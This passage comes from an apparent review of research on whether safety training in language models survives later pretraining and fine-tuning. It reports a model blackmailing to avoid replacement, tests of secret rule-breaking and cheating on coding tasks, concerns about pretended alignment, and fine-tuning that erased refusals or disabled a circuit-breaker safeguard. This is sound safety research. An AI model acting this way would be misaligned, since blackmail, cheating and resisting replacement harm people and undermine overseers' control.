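Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, controlled the content of the later training more carefully. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 100 million tokens of general instruction data and 8,192 practice assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

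When Baines and colleagues made the motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, and a model trained on documents about cost-cutting dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The motives in the documents had therefore survived a fair amount of unrelated training. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

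This fits the view that later training does the most damage where it contradicts the earlier lesson. The web phase would contain plenty of text that contradicts it, including a century of fiction about hostile machines. But the 164 examples directly demonstrated the tested task, and they came last. A novel about a murderous computer is much weaker evidence about how an assistant should answer, though there would be far more such text.

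The model also only partly learned to follow clauses that its practice assignments did not demonstrate. In a variant of the experiment, the assignments demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter. The gain shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Developers can therefore expect hardening to be only partly successful in situations they cannot demonstrate.

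### More capable models and more realistic tests

The models that Tice and colleagues trained were too weak for long tasks. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on 340 million tokens of misaligned documents, while a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

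As expected, of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven tests based on written answers. These covered subjects such as deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on difficult questions about human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained on neither in all seven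 tests. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may help by making the subject more prominent, however the AI in the documents behaves.

The agent tests gave each model chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. Results varied from test to test, and the averages for the three models did not differ significantly.

These results weaken the case for the documents but aren't conclusive. OpenAI tried only one type of document in one amount, and the researchers suggest that adding documents earlier might have a more lasting effect. The two models that trained on documents did so after pretraining, so the study tested whether the documents' effect lasts through reasoning training, not whether it lasts through training on web text.

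Anthropic had better results when it trained models on documents about the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a further experiment, the advantage from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

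Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. This suggests that behaviour described in documents lasts better when later training supports it. The documents' content may matter too, since Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a whole character. A web phase without replay resembles OpenAI's conditions more than Anthropic's, because it includes no training meant to reward the hardened behaviour.

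### Whether late fine-tuning would do as well

An online commenter on the first version of Tice and colleagues' study asked whether the order of the data mattered. The commenter proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of aligned documents, then applying the same post-training and further tuning. The commenter gave a 50% chance that this would produce similar persistence, and suspected that much of the benefit came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions.

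The team agreed that the experiment was worth running but gave two reasons why earlier insertion might still be better. First, the last steps of training are valuable for improving capability, and later fine-tuning can damage abilities that developers care about. Second, a model that enters post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to adopt a bad character that pretends to be aligned.

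The revised study included something close to the proposed experiment. One model trained on the documents only in its final billion tokens before post-training. Its misalignment rate ended at 9%, the same as for the model with documents throughout, although it saw only a small fraction as many documents. The reader's guess about order looks largely right on these tests. The results gave little support to the team's point about capability, since the late model averaged 47% on seven ability benchmarks and the model with documents throughout averaged 45%. The team's point about pretended alignment remains untested.

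Some evidence also supports the suspicion about resemblance. Tice and colleagues tried general fiction instead, including classic novels rewritten to feature a kind AI companion, and it helped much less than the targeted documents. They think this could be because stories are mostly plot and scenery, but accept that the main cause may be the targeted documents' similarity to the questions. Kutasov and colleagues' success with stories shows that fiction can work, at least in more capable models.

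Fine-tuning on conversations can come later still. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. The model's misalignment rate on three tests of harmful action, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found that chat fine-tuning gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash positive traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

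When Kutasov and colleagues presented the same content as documents and as conversations, the documents taught the facts of the constitution better, while the difference on open-ended questions was less clear. This result supports using documents over conversations, but developers can use documents late in training. No result here shows that early documents work better than the same documents given at the end.

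### What multiple-choice answers show about conduct

A multiple-choice test measures which of two described actions a model picks as the more likely or suitable answer, which is useful for small models that cannot carry out the actions. Tice and colleagues checked that their questions detect misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Their own models' misalignment scores rose sharply after the training on harmful advice.

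The GPT-5.2 result is also limited because a capable model can easily identify the answer the examiner wants. It could learn to choose that answer without becoming less likely to deceive someone during a real task. OpenAI also suggests that documents about alignment may make models better at detecting when they are being tested.

Small models have the opposite problem. Some choose the first option regardless of its content, which gives a misalignment rate of 50% when researchers average over both orders. Of the models in Tice and colleagues' study, the unfiltered one had the strongest bias towards one position in the order. Some of the gap between 45% and 9% may therefore reflect a model starting to respond to the content of the options, rather than a change in which content it favours.

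Baines and colleagues give the clearest example of a model's answers not matching its conduct. After the 164 contradictory assignments, their model mostly ignored the charter when assigning crews. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as those of the model that followed it. An examiner who only asked questions would therefore have missed the change in behavior.

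A model's answers can sometimes predict its behavior. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents, those that did better on open-ended questions about values were also less likely to blackmail. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

At the freeze, developers may have little choice but to test the model with multiple-choice questions. If they repeat those questions after the web phase, they will learn whether the model still gives the same answers. To learn how the model behaves, they would also have to give the hardened model and its control real tasks at that point, with real opportunities to misbehave.

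## Experiments that train on one corpus first and then switch

Researchers who study capability have trained models on one corpus, switched to a second, and measured what the first contributed. The safety experiments did not test this kind of sequence. The first corpora include bracket puzzles, computer code and Finnish text, so the results apply to refusals and values only by analogy.

### Learning that disappeared after the switch

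In pre-pretraining, researchers train a new model briefly on artificial or otherwise unusual data before its main training on natural language. They hope that simple patterns will teach general skills, such as keeping track of nested structure, that make language easier to learn. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested four such corpora:

- sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket eventually has a partner;
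- records of neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change over time under a randomly generated rule;
- lists of made-up names and values that the model has to look up later in the same sequence;
- code from GitHub.

Researchers tested whether the learning lasted by training on brackets, automata or code for the first 5% of a run's compute and on web text for the rest. Loss on the first corpus fell during the first phase but began to rise as soon as the web text started. In other runs, they used the same total compute on the same material but spread it across training, as 5% of every batch. Loss on that material kept falling until the end of training.

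The rise in loss on code is the most informative result. Loss on bracket puzzles would rise even if the model had kept the underlying skill, because a model that no longer trains on them would give bracket tokens little probability. But code shares most of its tokens with ordinary text, through comments and variable names, so the model keeps learning to predict those tokens from web text. Stern and colleagues conclude that training on web text progressively overwrites what a model has learned about code in particular.

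Validated prose is closer to web text than code is, so a model should forget less of it. Hardening dialogues should be harder to retain. They use ordinary words, but in a pattern (a harmful request followed by a refusal) that is uncommon on the web. They would also make up 0.01% of training, compared with 5% of compute in these runs.

### Whether the first phase was worth its compute

Even if a model forgets the first corpus, training on it could still help the model learn the second. Stern and colleagues tested this by holding total compute fixed and using between 0% and 10% of it for a first phase on synthetic data. They tried three settings: one where natural language was so scarce that the alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens, one where it was plentiful, and one where a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, 1% of them in the first phase. Using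 compute for synthetic data never gave a lower final loss on web text than using all of it for natural language, and even repeating the 100 million tokens worked better.

The long run, which began with 1% unusual data, is the closest in proportion to the pipeline, whose validated phase is 0.5% of training. Its final losses were very similar with and without the first phase. Stern and colleagues also ran a control whose first phase used C4, an ordinary web corpus, and it matched the baseline. This suggests that a short first phase of natural text does little harm. It does not show whether carefully checked text would help, because C4 is not carefully checked.

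The C4 control's final loss was worse when the researchers reset the optimizer state at the switch, so they carried the state over and used a single learning-rate schedule. A long web phase would probably make up for a reset, but carrying the state over adds almost no overhead.

Earlier studies had reported clear gains from pre-pretraining. Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these gains with a 400-million-parameter model that trained on 164 million tokens of automata and then about 9 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 5.4% lower than that of a model without the first phase. They then changed only the scale of the random numbers in the initial token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The model without the first phase improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the models disappeared.

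Much of the original gain may therefore have come from making up for a poor starting point. A test of the pipeline could go wrong in the same way if the developers tuned the hardened model more carefully than the control.

Some gains remained with better initialization. When the tokens for the first phase were added to the language budget rather than taken from it, training first on brackets and automata helped models that then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of language. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens, and the pipeline's web phase would be 10,000 times as long as that.

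### Effects that outlast the first corpus

A different experiment found a lasting benefit from early data. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, first trained small models to simulate a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Each example listed additions and removals, and the model had to predict what remained. The 135-million-parameter model then trained on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the 360-million-parameter model on 7.2 billion. The stack data added only about 1% to these token counts.

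Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a film was born. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. On the MuSiQue benchmark, the smaller model scored 3.9 points out of 100 higher than a model that had skipped the stack phase. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent benefit on questions that compare or combine separate facts. The gains did not show up in loss on web text, which was about the same with and without the stack phase in the smaller model and slightly worse with it in the larger one.

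Shinnick and colleagues also moved the stack phase to different points in the language training. It helped most at the start, helped less at 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, and gave no average gain at the end. Since the amount of stack training stayed the same, the extra 1% of data cannot explain this pattern. The advantage was present at every checkpoint they fine-tuned, the latest after billions of tokens of web text.

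This is good evidence that early training can change what a model learns from later text, an assumption the pipeline depends on. However, small changes to the first corpus could reverse the effect. When the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first, the models did worse on the questions than models with no first phase, though their loss on web text was again similar. Two hardening sets that look alike might also have quite different long-term effects, and developers who watched only the loss could miss this.

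#### How a model can forget the data and keep the effect

The two studies measured different things, so their results can both hold. Stern and colleagues tested whether a model could still predict its first corpus, and Shinnick and colleagues tested how well it learned something else. Shinnick and colleagues have not identified the mechanism, but one possibility is that training on stacks builds components that find the most recent relevant item in a sequence. Web training could then adapt those components for following chains of facts, while the model loses the ability to predict stack symbols.

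They partly ruled out a simpler explanation, that stack training helps only by giving the weights better sizes. After stack training, they shuffled the values within each group of weights, which kept their sizes but destroyed any structure. Most of the benefit on an artificial reasoning task disappeared. That test had no web phase, so it does not show whether a better initialization would have closed the gap on the natural-language questions.

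Stern and colleagues would expect a model that kept a general skill from the first corpus to keep at least some of its ability on that corpus. But *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* shows that early training can have a lasting effect even when a model forgets most of what it learned. In one experiment, image classifiers trained first on images with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. By the end they had forgotten most of the random labels, yet the small networks were still less accurate than ones that had started with correct labels.

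For safety, it matters whether hardening preserves refusal through the web phase or only makes it easier to teach again afterwards, much as Plantinga and colleagues' speech models relearned their first language faster. Easier relearning could help developers who plan to post-train the model anyway, but it would not protect checkpoints stolen during the web phase.

### When the first corpus makes the second harder to learn

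The image classifiers illustrate what *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* calls primacy bias, the extent to which early data impairs a model's ability to learn from later data. The paper measures it by comparing two models that go through the same second phase:

primacy sensitivity = final loss on the target corpus after starting with another corpus − final loss on it after starting with the target corpus

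Both final losses should come from models trained until performance stops improving. A positive value then means the early data did lasting harm.

The main language experiments used models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, each model trained either on English or on one of four other corpora: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on a mixture of 75% English and 25% text from the other corpus. At every size, models that began with another corpus ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that began with English. The gap varied with the corpus.

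The claim that large models avoid this bias rests mainly on the image classifiers, where the penalty was large in small networks and almost vanished in wide ones. But the researchers kept the task the same as the networks grew, so the wide ones had plenty of spare capacity. In the language experiments, they increased the training data along with model size. Developers usually do the same when they build larger models, so the image results are not a good reason to expect the penalty to fade as models grow.

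The paper's remedy is Exposure Therapy, which mixes some of the later corpus into training from the start. The researchers set aside a sample equal to 10% of the English corpus and, in both phases, replaced 30% of the updates with updates on that sample. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered the final English loss for every combination of corpora. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the other corpus.

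The models differed in how much English they trained on as well as when, and the difference in amount could be a simpler explanation for part of these results. The shares of English below follow from the training schedules.

| Training order | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other corpus first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
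| Other corpus first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The English-first models trained on more than twice as much English as the models that started on other data. The paper reports that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, in which case this difference would matter little. But the largest model trained on only 1.4 billion bytes of text, less than 1.5 bytes per parameter, and a model trained on so little text would normally still improve with more English. A fairer test would give every model the same total amount of English and change only the order.

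The impairment would probably be much smaller in the pipeline, since its first phase takes up 0.5% of training instead of half. But primacy bias resembles what the pipeline's designers want in one respect, because a model that resists being reshaped by web text may also have more difficulty learning from it. The image classifiers kept the impairment after losing the behaviour that caused it, which suggests that a developer might impair a model's learning and gain nothing in return.

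Exposure Therapy might help make hardening last. In one variant, 100-million-parameter models trained on English first, then on text containing no English. Adding some of the later corpus early on seemed to reduce how much English the models forgot and improve their learning of German and Finnish. For the pipeline, this would mean including web-style text before the freeze. Unchecked pages would spoil the clean checkpoint that developers want to audit, but validated web pages might serve the same purpose.

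### Why developers usually put their best data last

In the studies so far, the first corpus was a different kind of data from the second. Most developers face the narrower question of when in training to use the best part of a limited supply of text.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted 30 billion tokens of web text by a quality score and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on them. With a constant learning rate, training from the worst pages to the best gave a much lower loss on held-out high-quality text than a random order. When they reversed the order, the loss on that text rose as training moved to worse pages. The pipeline also moves from better text to worse, but in one step instead of gradually.

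Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, tested more directly where to place high-scoring text in training. Models that trained on high-scoring text only at the start did about as well as models that trained on text in random order. Ending with high-scoring text improved the results whatever came first, and ending with low-scoring text usually made them worse. Dai and colleagues suggest that using the best text early doesn't help because it leaves poorer text for the end.

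This is the main capability argument against using curated data only at the start, but it is weaker against using such data at the start and again later. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that trains on a whole educational web corpus in one phase, then on only its best 50%, 30% and 10% in the following phases, so the model sees the best pages several times. A second pass over 50 billion validated tokens after the web phase would lengthen the pipeline by about 0.5%. But most of the validated corpus's benefit to capability would then come from the second pass, and the first would need another justification.

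These quality scores also measure something different from validation. Text mostly scores well for being educational or resembling good answers to questions, so a high-scoring page can still contain dangerous instructions. A page that passes a safety check can also teach very little.

#### A theory of why late placement helps

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, offer an explanation based on a simplified linear model. They assume that good and bad data teach the same lesson but that bad data contains more random error. After training for time t, the remaining error is roughly

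remaining error ≈ t^(−s) + η × ∫ K(t − τ) × noise(τ) ÷ batch size(τ) dτ

with K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)). Here η is the learning rate, s reflects how easy the lesson is, and β describes how unevenly information is spread across the model's features. The first term shrinks as the model learns. The second adds up the noise from every earlier moment τ, and K reduces the weight of noise that entered long ago.

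If β is 2, for example, noise from 1,000 units of time before the end counts only about 1/32,000 as much as noise from the final moment, because later training has corrected almost all of it. Clean data does the most good at the end, when no training remains to correct errors. If developers also choose the best batch size at every point, then under the theory good data should still go last, except in one regime where its position doesn't matter.

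The theory is about capability and does not apply to hardening. It assumes that the later data gives the same training signal with more noise, but the web phase includes many examples of people doing what hardening trained the model not to do.

#### The falling learning rate

Putting the best data last conflicts with the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. The rate scales every update, so lowering it gives later examples less weight. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to travelling down a river valley to explain why developers lower the rate. At a high rate, the model moves quickly downstream but also bounces between the valley's sides. When the rate falls, the model settles to the valley floor, and the loss drops quickly.

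The model then sees the best data when it can change least. Luo and colleagues tested two ways of lowering the learning rate and one alternative, in which they kept the rate constant and averaged the last six checkpoints. The scores are averages over eight standard benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout | 49.13% | 49.73% |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56% | 50.34% |
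| Constant, with final checkpoints averaged | 49.94% | 50.95% |

Placing curated data late in training helped most when the learning rate stayed high. The differences are around one point or less, so the exact ranking matters less than the pattern, which also appeared in the validation losses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction in a much smaller model. Adding curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had been constant until then, but slightly reduced the score when the rate had been falling throughout.

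*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) helps explain the conflict with more than 250 training runs. In the main experiments, a model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 2 to 10 billion were mathematics. With a constant learning rate, the model learned mathematics best when all the mathematical text came at the end. When the rate fell throughout the second stage, starting the mathematics sooner and mixing it with web text worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics began and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics.

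The benefit of starting mathematics sooner is weak support for the pipeline, because even the earliest mathematics in those experiments came after 200 billion tokens of web text, and every schedule continued the mathematics to the end.

Bergsma and colleagues found that data helps most when it comes late in training, but before the learning rate gets close to zero. In one test, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. Code helped most when it came shortly before the cut, although the ordinary training loss fell fastest after it. In another test, they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Mathematics helped more in the middle of that stage than at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports the same pattern in how well finished models fit the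 batches they were trained on.

The largest Llama 3 model is an extreme case. Its developers reported that training on school mathematics problems at the end of pretraining greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the large model's final stage covered 40 million tokens, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero, so the model had almost no chance to learn from the problems.

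Their formula for predicting how well a finished model fits each batch makes the disadvantage of early data explicit. On a scale where 1 means no better than on unfamiliar text,

predicted loss = 1 − √c × t^m

where c is the update's relative share in the final weights, t is how far through training the batch came, from 0 to 1, and m is a number fitted to earlier runs. The validated phase ends at t = 0.005. Even with m equal to 1, the second factor would be at most 0.005, and larger values of m would make it smaller still. The predicted loss on the validated text would therefore be almost exactly 1.

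### What loss can reveal about a refusal or a value

Nearly all these studies measure loss or benchmark scores, which don't directly show whether a model would still refuse a harmful request. Loss averages over every token, while a refusal can depend on the first few words of an answer.

Suppose a hardening dialogue has 500 tokens, and the model's probability of beginning with a refusal falls from 90% to 10%. The loss on that token rises by about 2.2, but the average over the dialogue rises by only 0.0044. Someone watching the average would probably miss a near-complete change in behaviour. Now suppose the model still refuses but is less likely to reproduce the exact wording, so the probability of every token falls to nine-tenths of its earlier value. The average loss rises by 0.105, 24 times as much, although the model is just as safe.

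A rising loss on the hardening set is still a useful warning. Stern and colleagues recommend tracking loss on the first corpus throughout training as a rough sign of whether the model retains what it learned there, which takes few resources. But a steady loss would not show that the model still refuses as it was trained to, so it cannot replace measurements of the attack success rate.

The loss at the freeze also gives little indication of how much the model will later forget. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained them on a smaller target corpus of music texts or instructions, and then fine-tuned them on other data. In some runs they also mixed part of the target corpus into pretraining. In the smaller models, with music as the target, this early exposure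 made almost no difference to the loss on music straight after the second stage. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. When the total amount of music text was fixed, models retained it best if they saw some during pretraining and some in the second stage.

These three stages correspond to the validated, hardening and web phases. The result suggests that developers should mix some hardening examples into the validated phase instead of saving them all for later. But Feng and colleagues' final stage was 2% as long as their pretraining, while the web phase would be 200 times as long as the validated phase.

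Pretraining loss can mislead in a similar way. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate stayed constant during pretraining, even though lowering it usually gives a better pretraining loss. A developer who chose the frozen checkpoint with the lowest loss might therefore get one that is worse to build on.

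A model's values are even harder to judge from its loss. A model can predict a document about honesty well because it has learned what such documents contain, whether or not its own answers are honest. The dispatcher model that Baines and colleagues trained, for instance, still endorsed the charter it mostly didn't follow, so its loss on the charter documents could have stayed low throughout.

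## What further training does to behaviour a model has already learned

Most experiments on how safety training wears off start from a fully trained assistant. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned chat model could weaken its refusals even when the new data was harmless. Later measurements show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies greatly.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports one of the larger losses. Three successive rounds of training on specialist subjects lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model, by 47.8 points, from about 91 to about 44. The training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones.

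*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much less damage. The study used LoRA to adapt three chat models, with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, to medicine, law or finance, then gave them 200 harmful requests. In the safety-aligned models, the attack success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase, 10.3 points, came from training Google's Gemma-2 on medical questions. The models went through only one round of adaptation, on at most 15,000 examples, and the test presented each request directly, without a jailbreak.

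In Paramkusham's earlier results, a scoring error made safety appear to collapse in another of the models, Llama 3.2, by inflating its attack success rate several-fold. The scoring program recognized refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and it missed them when the model typed a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The same error could distort a measurement of retention, since a long web phase might change how a model punctuates its refusals without making it less likely to refuse.

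Researchers disagree about why training on harmless data weakens a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or a small part of the weights, and some harmless examples may have content that overrides it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the most damaging examples are those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the text it has to learn. If that also holds in pretraining, the start of the web phase could be especially damaging, because a model that has trained only on validated text would predict much of the web badly.

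### Raw text after alignment

Fine-tuning data usually consists of questions and answers, while the web phase uses mostly ordinary documents, so a closer test is to continue pretraining an aligned model on raw text. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1 billion tokens of general text in Traditional Chinese. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

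The toxicity test used prompts that tend to draw out hateful text, and the truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column of the table below compares the chat model's advantage over its base model before and after the Chinese training.

| Test | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
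| Toxicity, English prompts (lower is better) | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| Toxicity, Chinese prompts (lower is better) | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 78% |
| TruthfulQA, English (higher is better) | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 21% |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese (higher is better) | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 68% |

The last column is only a rough measure of retention because Li and Lee did not report results for the base model after the same Chinese training, which would be a proper control. They also did not test refusals.

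The toxicity results fit the idea that later training does the most damage in the contexts it covers. With English prompts, the model kept answering in English and was no more toxic than before. With Chinese prompts, the original chat model answered in English 99% of the time, but only 16% of the time after the extra training. The more often a model answered in Chinese, the more toxic its answers tended to be. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore come from the model switching to a language that its safety training had hardly covered.

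The drop in truthfulness is harder to explain this way. It was largest in English, even though the new text was not in English, and it left truthfulness close to the base model's level. General knowledge was barely affected, so the model had not simply become less capable.

The learning rate also mattered. Li and Lee used a low constant rate of 0.00003 for the main run. When they trained with LoRA at that rate, toxicity with Chinese prompts reached only 0.79, but at 0.0003 it reached 7.97. The web phase would probably need a rate closer to the higher one.

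Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) report more mixed results in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They trained chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on raw web text in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, with up to 250,000 documents for each. They updated only the layers nearest the input and output. English instruction-following dropped so far that the models were still worse at it than before, even after a repair method recovered 13 to 14 points. But scores on tests of toxicity and hate speech in the new languages rose, while truthfulness fell in one of the two models.

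Those safety scores compare the probabilities a model gives to harmless and harmful sentences, so a model that understands a language poorly will do badly whatever its values. Learning the language could raise the score without making the model safer. Poor comprehension would distort a frozen checkpoint's scores in the same way.

#### What the model goes back to

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) examined which abilities further training harms most. They trained four post-trained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on invented news articles or biomedical documents. In one model, standard fine-tuning lowered instruction-following by nearly 15 points and mathematics by more than 25. Abilities hardly changed if post-training had barely improved them. Across tasks, the gain from post-training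 correlated with the later loss at about 0.9.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models were reverting to their pretrained behaviour. This is consistent with elasticity, although they did not test safety.

Such a reversion has two possible explanations. The weights may retain a tendency to return to what the model learned first, in which case a hardened model should drift back towards behaviour from the validated phase, which might be acceptable. Or the model may simply be adapting to the new documents, which resemble its pretraining data. A hardened model would then drift towards web text even though it had never trained on any before. Both explanations predict the same result in an ordinary model, because pretraining came first and also consisted of raw text, but they would give different results in the pipeline.

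Some developers already avoid training a chat model on raw text. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes training the base model on that text instead, then adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

#### Encyclopedia text and a removed safeguard

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that suppresses knowledge instead of teaching refusal. It trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful material while keeping them the same on ordinary material. The researchers used it to block knowledge relevant to biological weapons in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

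Fine-tuning on the articles quickly disabled the safeguard, although the articles were not chosen for their biology. This is discouraging for hardening, because they were plain documents like those in the web phase. The model had learned the dangerous knowledge before circuit breaking suppressed it, so fine-tuning only had to make it accessible again. In the pipeline, by contrast, most dangerous knowledge would arrive after hardening.

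### Behaviour that disappears but leaves traces

A model that fails a safety test may still retain some of what it learned from safety training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example, based on an attack that Qi and colleagues devised. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples designed to change the identity it adopted, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten examples whose answers were refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

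Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch what counts as harmful. It had probably kept that knowledge but stopped using it to decide when to refuse. However, the model may instead have learned to refuse everything, which would also produce a high final score because the test contained only harmful requests.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested more carefully for traces of earlier training. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 towards a behaviour for up to 1,024 updates, then trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour score returned to the starting level. The first training still affected the probabilities that the reversed models gave to the text used in it. Models that had received more of that training also relearned the behaviour faster.

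This matches the faster relearning that Plantinga and colleagues found in speech models. It is uncertain how long such traces last in this case, because the reverse training stopped as soon as the behaviour disappeared, whereas the web phase would continue for millions of updates after that point.

### How a model learns affects how it forgets

Feng and colleagues found that their models forgot less about music during chemistry training if they had seen some music texts in pretraining. They also examined when and why this happens. They pretrained their smaller model on about 10 billion tokens, at most about 3% of them from the target corpus, then trained it on the target corpus, and finally on 200 million tokens of other text.

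In the first comparison, the models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, so another experiment kept the total the same. Every model went through the music corpus once, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it in pretraining and the rest in the second stage. Models that saw more of it in pretraining had a higher loss on music before the chemistry training but a lower loss afterwards.

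Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which makes sense as a compromise between learning the material well and retaining it. For retention alone, putting even more of the data early seems better, because the loss after chemistry training fell consistently as the early share increased.

#### Larger models and broader instructions

The researchers also tried a wide range of learning rates and other settings, then compared the best combinations of old and new skills each method could reach. Early exposure gave better combinations for all four sequences of music, instructions and chemistry they tested in the smaller model.

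Most of this held for a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The exception was FLAN, a collection of instructions, where early exposure did not noticeably improve retention. Early exposure did help with Tulu 3, a more modern and varied set of instructions. The exception matters because hardened behaviour is more like following instructions than like knowing about music, and FLAN was one of only two instruction sets the larger model trained on.

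In the second stage, mixing in 1% general text and applying dropout both added to the benefit of early exposure in the smaller model. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that no skill depends too heavily on any one part. In the larger model, dropout still helped, but the general text did little to help the model retain the target skill.

Feng and colleagues also ran a larger-scale check with OLMo 2, a public 7-billion-parameter model. They took the version fine-tuned on Tulu 3 and trained it further on 52 million tokens of chemistry. Forgetting was greatest on the examples that the base model had predicted worst. Among examples that the fine-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot those familiar to the base model roughly a quarter as much as the others.

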